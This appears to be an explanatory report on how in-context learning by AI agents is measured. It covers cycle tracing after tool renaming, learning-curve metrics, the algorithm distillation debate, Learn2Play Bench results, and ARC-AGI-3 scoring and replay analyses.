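|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
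| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

Without drift, both agents came close to the minimum of five actions by the last task. They could not have recalled what `fn_3d8a` does, because the names were random and new in every run. They must have improved by using the results of their earlier calls.

However, the agents were learning to match new names to familiar tools. There are about $3\times10^{29}$ ways to assign 28 names to 28 tools, so they had much to learn. But a model that has seen many computer systems has already learned what listing a directory or decoding text does, and it can recognise either from a single output. It may therefore succeed by repeating task identification for each tool. The benchmark also reports success or failure rather than a graded reward, and Toh and colleagues did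 not test whether the agents needed the success-or-failure signal, so the results mainly concern learning from observations.

### Tracing a cycle

Drift makes part of the agent's record of its tools wrong, but the agent can still use the record to correct the errors. Suppose that tool A reads files, B lists directories and C tests connections. After the drift, A tests connections, B reads files and C lists directories. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and gets a connection test. Its record lists connection tests under C, so C must now do something else, and the agent tries C next. C lists directories, which the record lists under B, so the agent then calls B and reads its file.

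Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. In their benchmark, each drift moves seven tools around one such circle. Tracing the circle takes at most seven calls, the last of which the agent needed anyway, so finding a moved tool adds at most six calls. The agent needs an up-to-date record from before the drift and the assumption that each tool has one name. It does not need to know how many tools have moved, or that they moved in a circle. It can recognise a tool under a new name because the labels in the tool's output stay the same.

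Each task needs four of the 28 tools, and 21 tools stay where they were. The expected cost per task after one drift is the probability that at least one needed tool has moved, multiplied by six:

$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right)\times 6 = 0.708\times 6 \approx 4.25$$

If two of the needed tools have moved, finding the second takes no extra calls, because tracing the first reveals the whole circle. By comparison, trying other names at random takes an average of 14 extra calls to find one moved tool.

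The formula slightly underestimates the number of actions needed, because it assumes that the agent can identify each tool from one call. Nine of the tools take no parameters, so if the agent passes a parameter to one of them, the error message might fit several. But even if every step took two calls, the agent would need only about nine actions on average.

### How the agents searched

From the second task to the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 23.7 actions per task beyond the necessary five, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. These are 5.6 and 7.5 times the expected number of actions for cycle tracing. However, some of these extra actions are ordinary exploration and not a result of drift. Subtracting the extra actions the same agents used without drift leaves 18.8 and 20.6, or 4.4 and 4.8 times the expected number.

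The agents' records were also incomplete. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the 28 tools and Sonnet about 22. If the moved tools were chosen at random, an agent that knows 21 tools, including the one it needs, has a 13% chance of knowing the other six in the circle. An agent tracing the circle after the first drift would therefore usually have reached a tool it didn't know and had to stop.

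Errors in the record then accumulate. Sonnet took only 7.5 more actions than without drift on its second task, which followed a single drift, but 36 more on its fifth, which followed four. By the fifth task, a tool that the agent had not used since the first task had a 68% chance of having moved at least once. Toh and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 4.25 holds only if the record was up to date before the drift.

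A second measure, which depends less on a complete record, is how often an agent called the next name in the chain within three actions of finding that a name had changed. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% if it had chosen at random among the names it had mapped. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Sonnet's small difference is probably not due to chance, but it did not use the method consistently. More reasoning made Sonnet's searches less wasteful but did not make it follow the chain more often.

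Toh and colleagues also count calls to outdated tool names, which they interpret as *belief inertia*, a failure to give up an old belief. Under drift, Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.75, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93. The count is hard to interpret because an agent has to call an old name at least once to discover that it has changed. In cycle tracing, every call is to a name whose tool has moved. If the count includes all of these calls, an agent that traced perfectly would make about five per task, more than any of these agents made.

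Repeating a call that has already returned the wrong kind of result is better evidence of inertia. In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B had found a tool that searches files. After a drift, calls to the same tool name returned empty results, and the agent kept trying different search terms. This was partly reasonable, since a working search also returns an empty result when nothing matches. But the labels in the output belonged to a different tool, and the agent did not act on that clue.

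Written notes helped the agents remember but did not lead them to the more efficient method. When the harness kept a table of tools and procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10 of 20 runs with all three disturbances, up from 4. Under drift alone, it still followed the chain only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random choice. In one run it noticed a drift and decided to clear its table of tools, although three-quarters of the names had not moved and it needed the old entries for the others to trace the circle. Toh and colleagues nevertheless describe this as useful pruning.

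This inefficiency is not evidence of retrieval. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every run under drift, which it could not have done by relying on its old record. An exhaustive search is slow, but the agent still uses the results of its actions to find the new names. An agent may also need several odd results before it detects that its tools have changed, just as an ideal learner needs several losses before it switches arms in a reversal test.

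*Experience Rot* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a memory containing an outdated constraint. They rarely checked the original record when they had two actions for verification, but checked it in 88.7% of cases when they had four. A tester who sees an agent follow an outdated belief should therefore repeat the test with more actions for verification before concluding that the agent cannot revise the belief.

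### Tools with unfamiliar functions

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests whether agents can learn to use poorly documented tools by observing what they do. Its three environments cover general function calling, chess and long searches for information. The test is realistic because documentation for real software is often incomplete. But chess and searching are familiar, so an agent can fill many of the gaps with what it learned in training.

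A stronger test of learning would use tools with functions that no ordinary tool has. Suppose the agent has to produce a given pattern of lit and unlit lamps in a ring of six. The tool `fn_k7` takes the number of a lamp. It switches that lamp and the one two places further on, but only if the agent's previous call went to a different tool. For each run, the tester randomly picks one of five positions for each tool's second lamp, relative to the first, and one of four conditions for when the tool works. Each tool then has 20 possible rules, and a set of three tools has 8,000 possible combinations. The tester also has to check that the tools can produce the pattern.

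An agent that matched `fn_k7` to a known tool would probably treat it as a light switch and keep getting the second lamp wrong. To check what the agent has learned, the tester can ask it to predict the effect of a call it has not made. If the agent has used `fn_k7` only on lamps 2 and 3, and predicts that using it on lamp 5 will switch lamps 5 and 1, it has learned a rule rather than just repeating recorded results.

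The tester should also run the told-rule and no-memory controls, and an equally difficult version with ordinary light switches. Halfway through the run, the tester can change the second lamp for one tool and leave the other two tools alone. An agent that understands its record should then correct that tool's rule and keep using the other two.

Training can still help in this test, because puzzles with connected lamps already exist and an agent may bring a general routine such as "try each tool and note what changes". But no such routine contains the rules of a particular run, so an agent that correctly predicts the results of new calls must have learned those rules during the run.

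## Measuring improvement over repeated attempts

When an agent attempts a task many times, the tester can plot its score against the attempt number. This *learning curve* shows when the score improved and whether the improvement lasted, but it can overstate or understate how much the agent learned.

### Building the curve

The tester fixes the number of attempts in advance, sets the same limit on actions and computation for each, and records every final score. A single run is noisy, so the tester repeats the series several times, starting each time from an empty record, and then averages the scores for the first attempts, the second attempts and so on. If the games use different scales, the tester converts each score to a percentage of the best possible score.

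It is tempting to plot the best score so far, but this can never fall, and it rises even for an agent that learns nothing. Suppose an agent's scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100. After $n$ attempts, its best score averages

$$100\times\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which gives 50, 67, 75, 80 and 83 over five attempts. This looks like a typical learning curve, steep at first and then levelling off, but lucky retries produced all of it. A plot of the separate attempts would stay flat at 50.

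Scores can rise over separate attempts even if the agent doesn't understand the task any better. In a game without chance, an agent that once found a winning sequence by accident can copy it from its record. It has learned which moves worked, but perhaps not why. The agent may also reason for longer in later attempts, or start writing programs to help it. To check whether this extra computation explains the rise, the tester can give the larger budget to an agent with no record of earlier attempts. If that agent scores as well on its first attempt as the experienced one, the extra computation explains the rise.

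A language model might also imitate improvement. Its training data include many accounts of people who fail at first and do better later, so it could play less carefully in an attempt labelled "1" than in one labelled "5", even if it learned nothing in between. The tester can check for this by telling a fresh copy of the model, with no record of earlier attempts, that it is on its fifth attempt. If it does better than a fresh copy told it is on its first, the gain comes from the label rather than from learning.

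A flat curve can also have several causes. An agent that scores 100 on its first attempt has no room to improve, even if it learned the rules during that attempt. The task can also be so hard that the agent never earns a reward to learn from, or the run can end before the agent starts to improve.

### The dispute over algorithm distillation

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret a rising performance curve in the work that gave in-context reinforcement learning its name. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded conventional learning algorithms as each practised one task and went from incompetent to good at it. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because the actions improved over each record, the researchers reasoned that the transformer could predict them accurately only if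 it learned how to improve.

One test was Dark Room, a 9×9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the centre, sees only its own coordinates and has 20 steps per attempt. It earns a reward whenever it reaches the goal, which stays in the same place throughout a run. The transformer improved from attempt to attempt with its weights fixed, and needed less experience than the algorithm it imitated. A second transformer, trained only on the records of experts, mostly failed to improve. Laskin and colleagues concluded that their method turned a reinforcement learning algorithm into one that works entirely in context.

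Critics objected that the tasks were too similar to support this conclusion. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and a much simpler rule would produce the same curve: go back to the square where an earlier attempt earned a reward, or wander if none did. The goal is 4.4 steps from the centre on average, so one remembered success is enough for nearly perfect play. The critics also found the comparison with expert records unconvincing, because experts nearly always reach the goal and a model trained on their records has little chance to learn what to do after a failure. They would have been more impressed by a model that trained on Dark Room and then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

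Others replied that narrow tasks were a reasonable first step, and that the simple rule might be only part of the explanation. The paper's harder tests also offer some support for its claim. In one, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations. The transformer did almost as well as possible, although its training had covered fewer than 2,000 combinations. But those training tasks would have placed the key on each of the 81 squares about 25 times, so the test used familiar locations in new combinations. An agent could succeed by remembering two rewarded squares instead of one.

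A bandit with ten arms gives better evidence. The reward favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as the standard formula it had learned from, so it was not just repeating a habit of choosing odd arms. The recurrent network of Duan and colleagues, trained on the same kind of bandit, did not adapt to the change. However, even-numbered arms had sometimes been better in training, so the right answer started with a low but nonzero probability, as with the rare changed lock on the chest.

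The transformer did use its experience. Its training data didn't show where the goal was in a particular run, so it couldn't have found the goal reliably just by imitating a pattern of improvement. But for most of these tasks, the simplest explanation is task identification, in which the model uses the reward to identify which of many known goals it faces. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues define in-context reinforcement learning as solving new tasks. Algorithm distillation meets that definition if a new goal in a familiar room counts as a new task, which the critics denied.

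A long curve can also suggest that the agent is drawing on more attempts than it is. The Dark Room runs lasted 1,000 attempts, but the transformer's input held only the most recent steps. Laskin and colleagues found that a window of two to four attempts was enough for nearly perfect play. By the end of a run, the agent was relying on a few recent successes.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games whose rules an agent is unlikely to know or guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, reads what each action does, and gets a score at the end of the attempt. Outcomes involve no chance.

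Each run gives the agent five attempts in 15 of the games and ten in the other five, which are the hardest. The agent plays three runs of every game and starts each one without a record of the others. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the proven maximum in 14 of the games and an estimate or a partial result in the rest. Each of the five hardest games counts three times as much as each of the others, so the two groups have equal weight in the total.

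*Max* is the best score in each run, averaged over runs, and *Mean* is the average over all attempts. Two further measures describe improvement. *Learning Gain* (LG) compares the end of a run with its beginning. If $y_t$ is the average score on attempt $t$ and a run has $T$ attempts,

$$\text{LG}=\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T}y_t-\sum_{t=1}^{k}y_t\right),\qquad k=\min\left(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor\right)$$

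For five attempts, $k$ is 2, and for ten it is 3. *Learning Slope* (LS) is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

$$\text{LS}=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the attempt numbers and scores.

In an invented example, an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 45 and 65 on five attempts. The first two scores average 25 and the last two average 55, so the Learning Gain is 30 points. The attempt numbers differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each score by the corresponding difference and adding the results gives −40 − 30 + 0 + 45 + 130 = 105. Dividing this by the sum of the squared differences, 10, gives a Learning Slope of 10.5 points per attempt.

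Suppose another agent scores 20, 80, 80, 80 and 80. It learned everything from one attempt, yet its Learning Gain is also 30, because the second score counts as part of the beginning. An agent that worked out the rules during its first attempt and scored 80 throughout would have a Learning Gain of zero. Measuring such an agent requires a different metric, such as action efficiency, which is the number of actions it needs on its first attempt.

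Slopes are also hard to compare between runs of different lengths. If an agent's score rises steadily from 20 to 60, its slope is 10 over five attempts but only 4.4 over ten, while its Learning Gain is almost the same, at 30 and 31. Averaging slopes over short and long runs therefore gives more weight to improvement in the short ones.

### The main results

Li and colleagues compared 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets an agent run programs and keep files. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The table shows some of the results.

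| Model and harness | Learning Gain | Learning Slope | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | +5.22 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | +5.88 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | +5.13 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | +6.30 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | +17.1 | +4.24 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | +14.5 | +3.71 | 57.0 | 41.1 |
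| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | +9.2 | +1.83 | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | +27.1 | +6.59 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | +22.2 | +5.66 | 74.3 | 54.8 |

Among the models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. The older Claude Opus 5 beat both on all four measures when it ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher on the Max measure in Codex than in OpenCode, so the scores depend on both the model and its harness.

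Qwen's lead in improvement is uncertain. The run-to-run standard deviation of the slope is 1.18 for Qwen and 0.83 for Opus 5.5. With three runs per game, the difference of 1.08 between their slopes is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Qwen's lead over GPT-6 Astra is even smaller. The large gap between these models and GPT-5 Mini is much more reliable.

Some flat stretches in the scores came from the agents' beliefs. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, one run with Opus 5 scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. This agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between attempts. Its scores levelled off because, after one combination of gems failed, the new instructions wrongly ruled out many combinations that the agent had never tried.

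An agent can also know a rule before its score improves. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 had discovered which guests and rooms did not go together, but it filled the rooms one by one until none was safe for the last guest. On its next attempt, it kept rooms free for guests with fewer options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had changed too, so Li and colleagues treat the new plan, not the higher score, as the evidence of learning.

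### Erasing the record

For three models, Li and colleagues also compared an agent that lost its record after each attempt with one that received the full histories of earlier attempts. Both agents used a simpler harness than OpenCode.

| Model | Learning Gain, record erased | Learning Gain, full histories | Max, record erased | Max, full histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
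| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 improved by far more than chance would explain when they had a record, while none of the three agents improved without one. This is the best evidence in the study that agents carried knowledge from one attempt to the next.

The 5.1-point fall in Opus 5's score is odd, because an agent without a record of earlier attempts should stay level. The decline was clearer in the games that change between attempts, so the later versions may have been harder. When Li and colleagues extended all of the changing games to ten attempts, the score fell by only 0.4 points per attempt. If later versions were harder, the gain of 11.4 points understates how much the histories helped.

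Reporting only the maximum score would have hidden much of this. GPT-5 Mini had the same average maximum with and without its histories, but its average score over all attempts was 37.3 with them and 30.5 without. Kimi K3 averaged only 31.9 without a history, but its maximum was still 54.7.

The erased runs also show roughly what agents can do without earlier attempts. The three models averaged between 30 and 37, and these scores reflect prior knowledge, luck and whatever the models learned within an attempt. The comparison does not show whether the final scores in the histories mattered, because the histories also describe what every action did. The random-reward control would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of those descriptions.

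OpenCode, where the gains were larger, had no erased run. For Opus 5, the Learning Gain was 21.3 in OpenCode and 11.4 with full histories in the simpler harness. Some of the difference may come from computation. In Model Auditor, the agent has to predict the outputs of an unknown machine. On its fourth attempt, Opus 5 began using a program to search for the machine's hidden numbers. On its fifth, it added a standard algebraic method to check that its solution was the only one. It scored 100 both times. The agent needed its observations, but it already knew the mathematics, and a new agent that started with the same programs might have scored well much sooner.

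### The same rule in a new situation

An agent that plays an identical game ten times can improve by repeating the moves that worked. To find out how much of the improvement comes from this repetition, the tester can change the visible situation on every attempt while keeping the rule the same. In Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. Knowing the king's tastes still helps the agent with a new menu, whereas remembering "serve the first dish" does not.

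Li and colleagues ran both versions of their ten changing games, with ten attempts in each. The last column shows how much of the slope remained when the situation changed.

| Agent | Slope, same situation | Slope, changed situation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
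| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation stayed the same but second slowest when it changed, so a test that used only identical games would have ranked it first. More than half of its improvement apparently depended on details of one situation, while Opus 5 kept most of its improvement when the situation changed.

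The records of individual runs show the difference. In the workplace game, three agents faced the same set of new bosses on their tenth attempt. Opus 5 had learned to tell from a boss's desk which actions that boss would like, and scored the maximum of 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested the bosses' preferences from scratch and scored 67. In Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had rejected dishes in that position.

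An agent that solves an identical game early has no room left to improve, which lowers its slope and can push the share above 100% even if the agent learns no better when the situation changes. Scoring 20 once and then 90 nine times gives a slope of 3.8, while a steady climb from 20 to 90 over ten attempts gives 7.8. The slopes also vary between runs. In the main results on the changing games, their standard deviations in OpenCode ranged from about 1 to 2.2 points, so the small differences for Qwen and Opus 5 may be due to chance.

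The control distinguishes an agent that uses a general rule from one that repeats a memorised sequence of moves. It can't show whether the rule was new to the agent, because that depends on how unusual Li and colleagues made their games. An agent that already expected a boss's desk to reveal the boss's tastes would also do well in every new situation.

### Comparing agents with people

In the same study, 21 to 30 college students played each game. They used the same interface, without AI tools or code, and could earn a bonus for the highest scores. Li and colleagues report that the best human players had higher peak scores than any agent, with a Max of 84.3 against 81.8 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

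The human figure uses the player with the highest peak in each game, so it can combine the best results of up to 20 different people, while the figure for an agent averages all three of its runs. Selecting the highest peak favours lucky players as well as skilled ones. If 25 players were equally good and their peaks varied only by chance, following a bell curve, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average. In PrimordialSoup, the chosen player scored 100 on the first attempt, which left no improvement to measure.

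Across all players, the average Max was 43.6, the Mean 31.2 and the Learning Gain 10.4. Ten of the 11 models in OpenCode beat all three averages. The average student therefore learned less than most of these agents, though some students may have learned more than any agent. To compare the best human result with an agent's best, a tester would need to run each agent about 25 times and choose its highest peak in the same way. The ban on code also put people at a disadvantage in games such as Model Auditor.

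Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more than agents do. In the games that stayed the same, the three best players repeated less of their previous sequence of actions than agents based on Opus 5 did (a similarity of 0.54 against 0.66). After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% (52 of 238) for the agents. The difference in new bests is small for so few cases. Choosing players by their highest score also favours those who set a new best, and some of the agents had no record of earlier attempts. The difference in repetition is more informative, though a changed sequence of actions is not always a useful experiment.

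### An earlier study with familiar games

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* that people learn faster than models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems and two games. In Twenty Questions, the model has to identify one of 157 listed words by asking yes-or-no questions. In Who is Undercover, one player secretly has a different word from the others, and the players try to work out who it is from each other's clues.

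All three tasks were of a familiar kind. Wang and colleagues avoided standard bandits because models may already know good strategies for them, and they chose games that reward general strategies over remembered answers. But Twenty Questions also has a well-known strategy, which is to roughly halve the remaining words with each question. The advice the models wrote after playing was mostly of this sort, such as starting with broad categories, so experience may have reminded them of a strategy they already had.

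Each model played five rounds, wrote itself advice based on the results, and then played test rounds with and without that advice. In Twenty Questions, the advice raised scores by 4% to 6%. As a control, the models also wrote advice from the rules alone, and that advice lowered their scores by 9% to 48%. So the gain did not come just from adding advice to the prompt. On the AIME problems, advice from experience made no difference for Claude and lowered the scores of the other two models.

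Wang and colleagues report that Claude's win rate in Who is Undercover improved by 25%, from 12.5% to 15.6%, which is one extra win in 32 test games. Advice that Claude had written from the rules, before playing, raised its win rate to 31.3%. For the other two models, advice from the rules cut the win rate by at least half. These results are too small and inconsistent to show learning.

Eight students then played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions. All eight averaged higher over their rounds than Claude, which made the best use of its experience among the models. This comparison includes every participant, so in one respect it is fairer than choosing the best of 25. But it covers only eight people and models that are now old, and people know the game too. The result may show how quickly people apply a familiar strategy, and it is weak evidence of how they would learn a new rule.

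The two studies also differ on how an agent should keep its experience. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that advice worked better than the full record, so they used advice in the main study. Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 did better with full histories than with any of four methods that condensed them, while Opus 5 did at least as well with some of those methods as with full histories. Newer models may handle long records better, and general advice may be more useful in a familiar game than in one whose rules the agent is still working out.

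## Frontier agents in games without instructions

An agent can also learn within a single attempt, which a curve over many attempts may miss. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games that ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, tests this kind of learning. An agent plays each game without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch, and one reached 99.9% in September. How much of that rise reflects better learning is disputed, because scores also depend on the harness and perhaps on how developers trained their models.

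### What the agent has to find out

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The launch prompt told it that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, but not what winning meant or what any action did. The grid changes only when the agent acts, so quick reactions do not help.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes win by luck. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level one time in 355. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so an agent that forgets the rules between levels has to discover them again. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas, for instance that objects persist, block one another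 and fall.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leakage. It keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so scores on different sets aren't directly comparable.

ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved every level on first contact. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. OpenAI estimates, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the average human tester scored only 48%.

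The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a practical rule for novelty. Two games are too alike if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solution programs combined. If the separate programs have 200 lines each, a joint program of 200 lines disqualifies the pair, but one of 210 lines does not. The rule therefore excludes only near-copies, where a solution to one game solves the other with almost no extra code. Two games could share most of their mechanics and still pass.

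The rule also compares the games only with each other. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, but they could not check their games against whatever a developer might later generate for training.

### How the score works

For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and uses the median number of actions as the human baseline $h_l$. If the agent completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions, its score for that level is

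$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps 25% of a level's credit, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Reasoning and calculations inside the agent do not lower the score. The paper's formula squares the capped value, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

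$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. Suppose a game has six levels, and people need 10, 20, 30 and 40 actions for the first four. An agent takes 10, 40, 30 and 80, and then gets stuck on the fifth. Its scores on the first four levels are 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25. Weighted by level number, they add up to 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5 out of a possible 21, so the game score is 26%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

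A low score is hard to interpret because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent could score 7.8% by completing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a human, which would mean it had learned all the rules, though slowly. It could also score 7.8% by completing only the first level or two of each game at human speed.

At launch, ARC Prize also stopped any agent once it had used five times as many actions as humans on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, because finishing a level that slowly would earn only 4% of its credit. But a stopped agent also never reaches the later levels, where it might have played efficiently after working out the rules.

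The score measures planning as well as learning, so an agent that knows every rule can still lose credit by taking a roundabout route. A tester interested in learning should therefore look at both the score and how the agent played.

### What the replays show

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The researchers examined 160 replays from the public games, along with the models' written reasoning. For each game, they wrote down a correct strategy and had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare it with the model's reasoning. They then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand.

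Agents most often failed by learning what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. In ls20, the player moves through a maze and changes a symbol until it matches the one at the goal. GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and scored 0%. In a game about mirrored shapes, it described the mirror effect correctly but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on what it had seen. ARC Prize concludes that the models built a theory of the whole game from a visual resemblance, then wasted actions testing it.

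An agent that is identifying the task behaves this way when the right task is not among those it knows. Evidence against Breakout only makes another familiar game, such as Tetris, seem more likely to it.

The replays also show a model winning a level with a wrong theory of how the game works. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus believed a click teleported the character it was controlling. It still completed the first level in 37 actions, because the layout happened to allow a solution that fitted this belief. The second level required pushing and matching shapes. Opus now assumed it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, because the first level carries little weight.

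A tester who counted only completed levels would have concluded that Opus had learned the rules of the first level. Asking Opus to predict the effect of a click in a new position could have revealed the mistake. Even a correct theory isn't always enough. In the mirror game, Opus understood the first level by its fourth step and discovered the second level's new rule after 227 steps, but then invented further rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

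A model's written explanation may leave out what determined its action, and a model can mention Tetris as a loose comparison without playing as if it were in Tetris. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" that asked for more explicit descriptions. That request may have changed how the model played, and GPT-5.5's official score comes from other runs. ARC Prize's post gives examples but no counts, so we do not know how many of the 160 replays show each failure.

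The evidence is stronger when an agent's actions match its explanation, such as when it says that it must fill the targets by clicking and then clicks on them repeatedly. The Breakout example depends more on the model's wording, although the 0% score confirms that whatever theory it acted on did not work.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

The table lists official scores on the semi-private games, in roughly the order the models appeared. Every model used ARC Prize's own harness.

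| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize slightly changed the test conditions partway through. Its new prompt, announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, explicitly invites the model to pass notes to its next turn. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt may have helped the later models, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.5% to 62.7% among models that all used it.

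Claude Opus 5 was the first model to get well beyond the opening levels. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to the news site The Decoder, the model translated the games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra kept short symbolic notes on where objects were, which grid position controlled which mechanism, and what it planned to do next. One note listed the coordinates of three controls and what each one did. The published examples come from public games, which a developer could have used in training, so the model may have already known these details. The score on the semi-private games is stronger evidence of learning during the task, because a model without prior access to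 those games had to discover their rules by playing.

### How much depends on retained history

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older part, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

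| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed each level, so some testers may have used fewer actions than Astra. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

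*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (from the news site TNW) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

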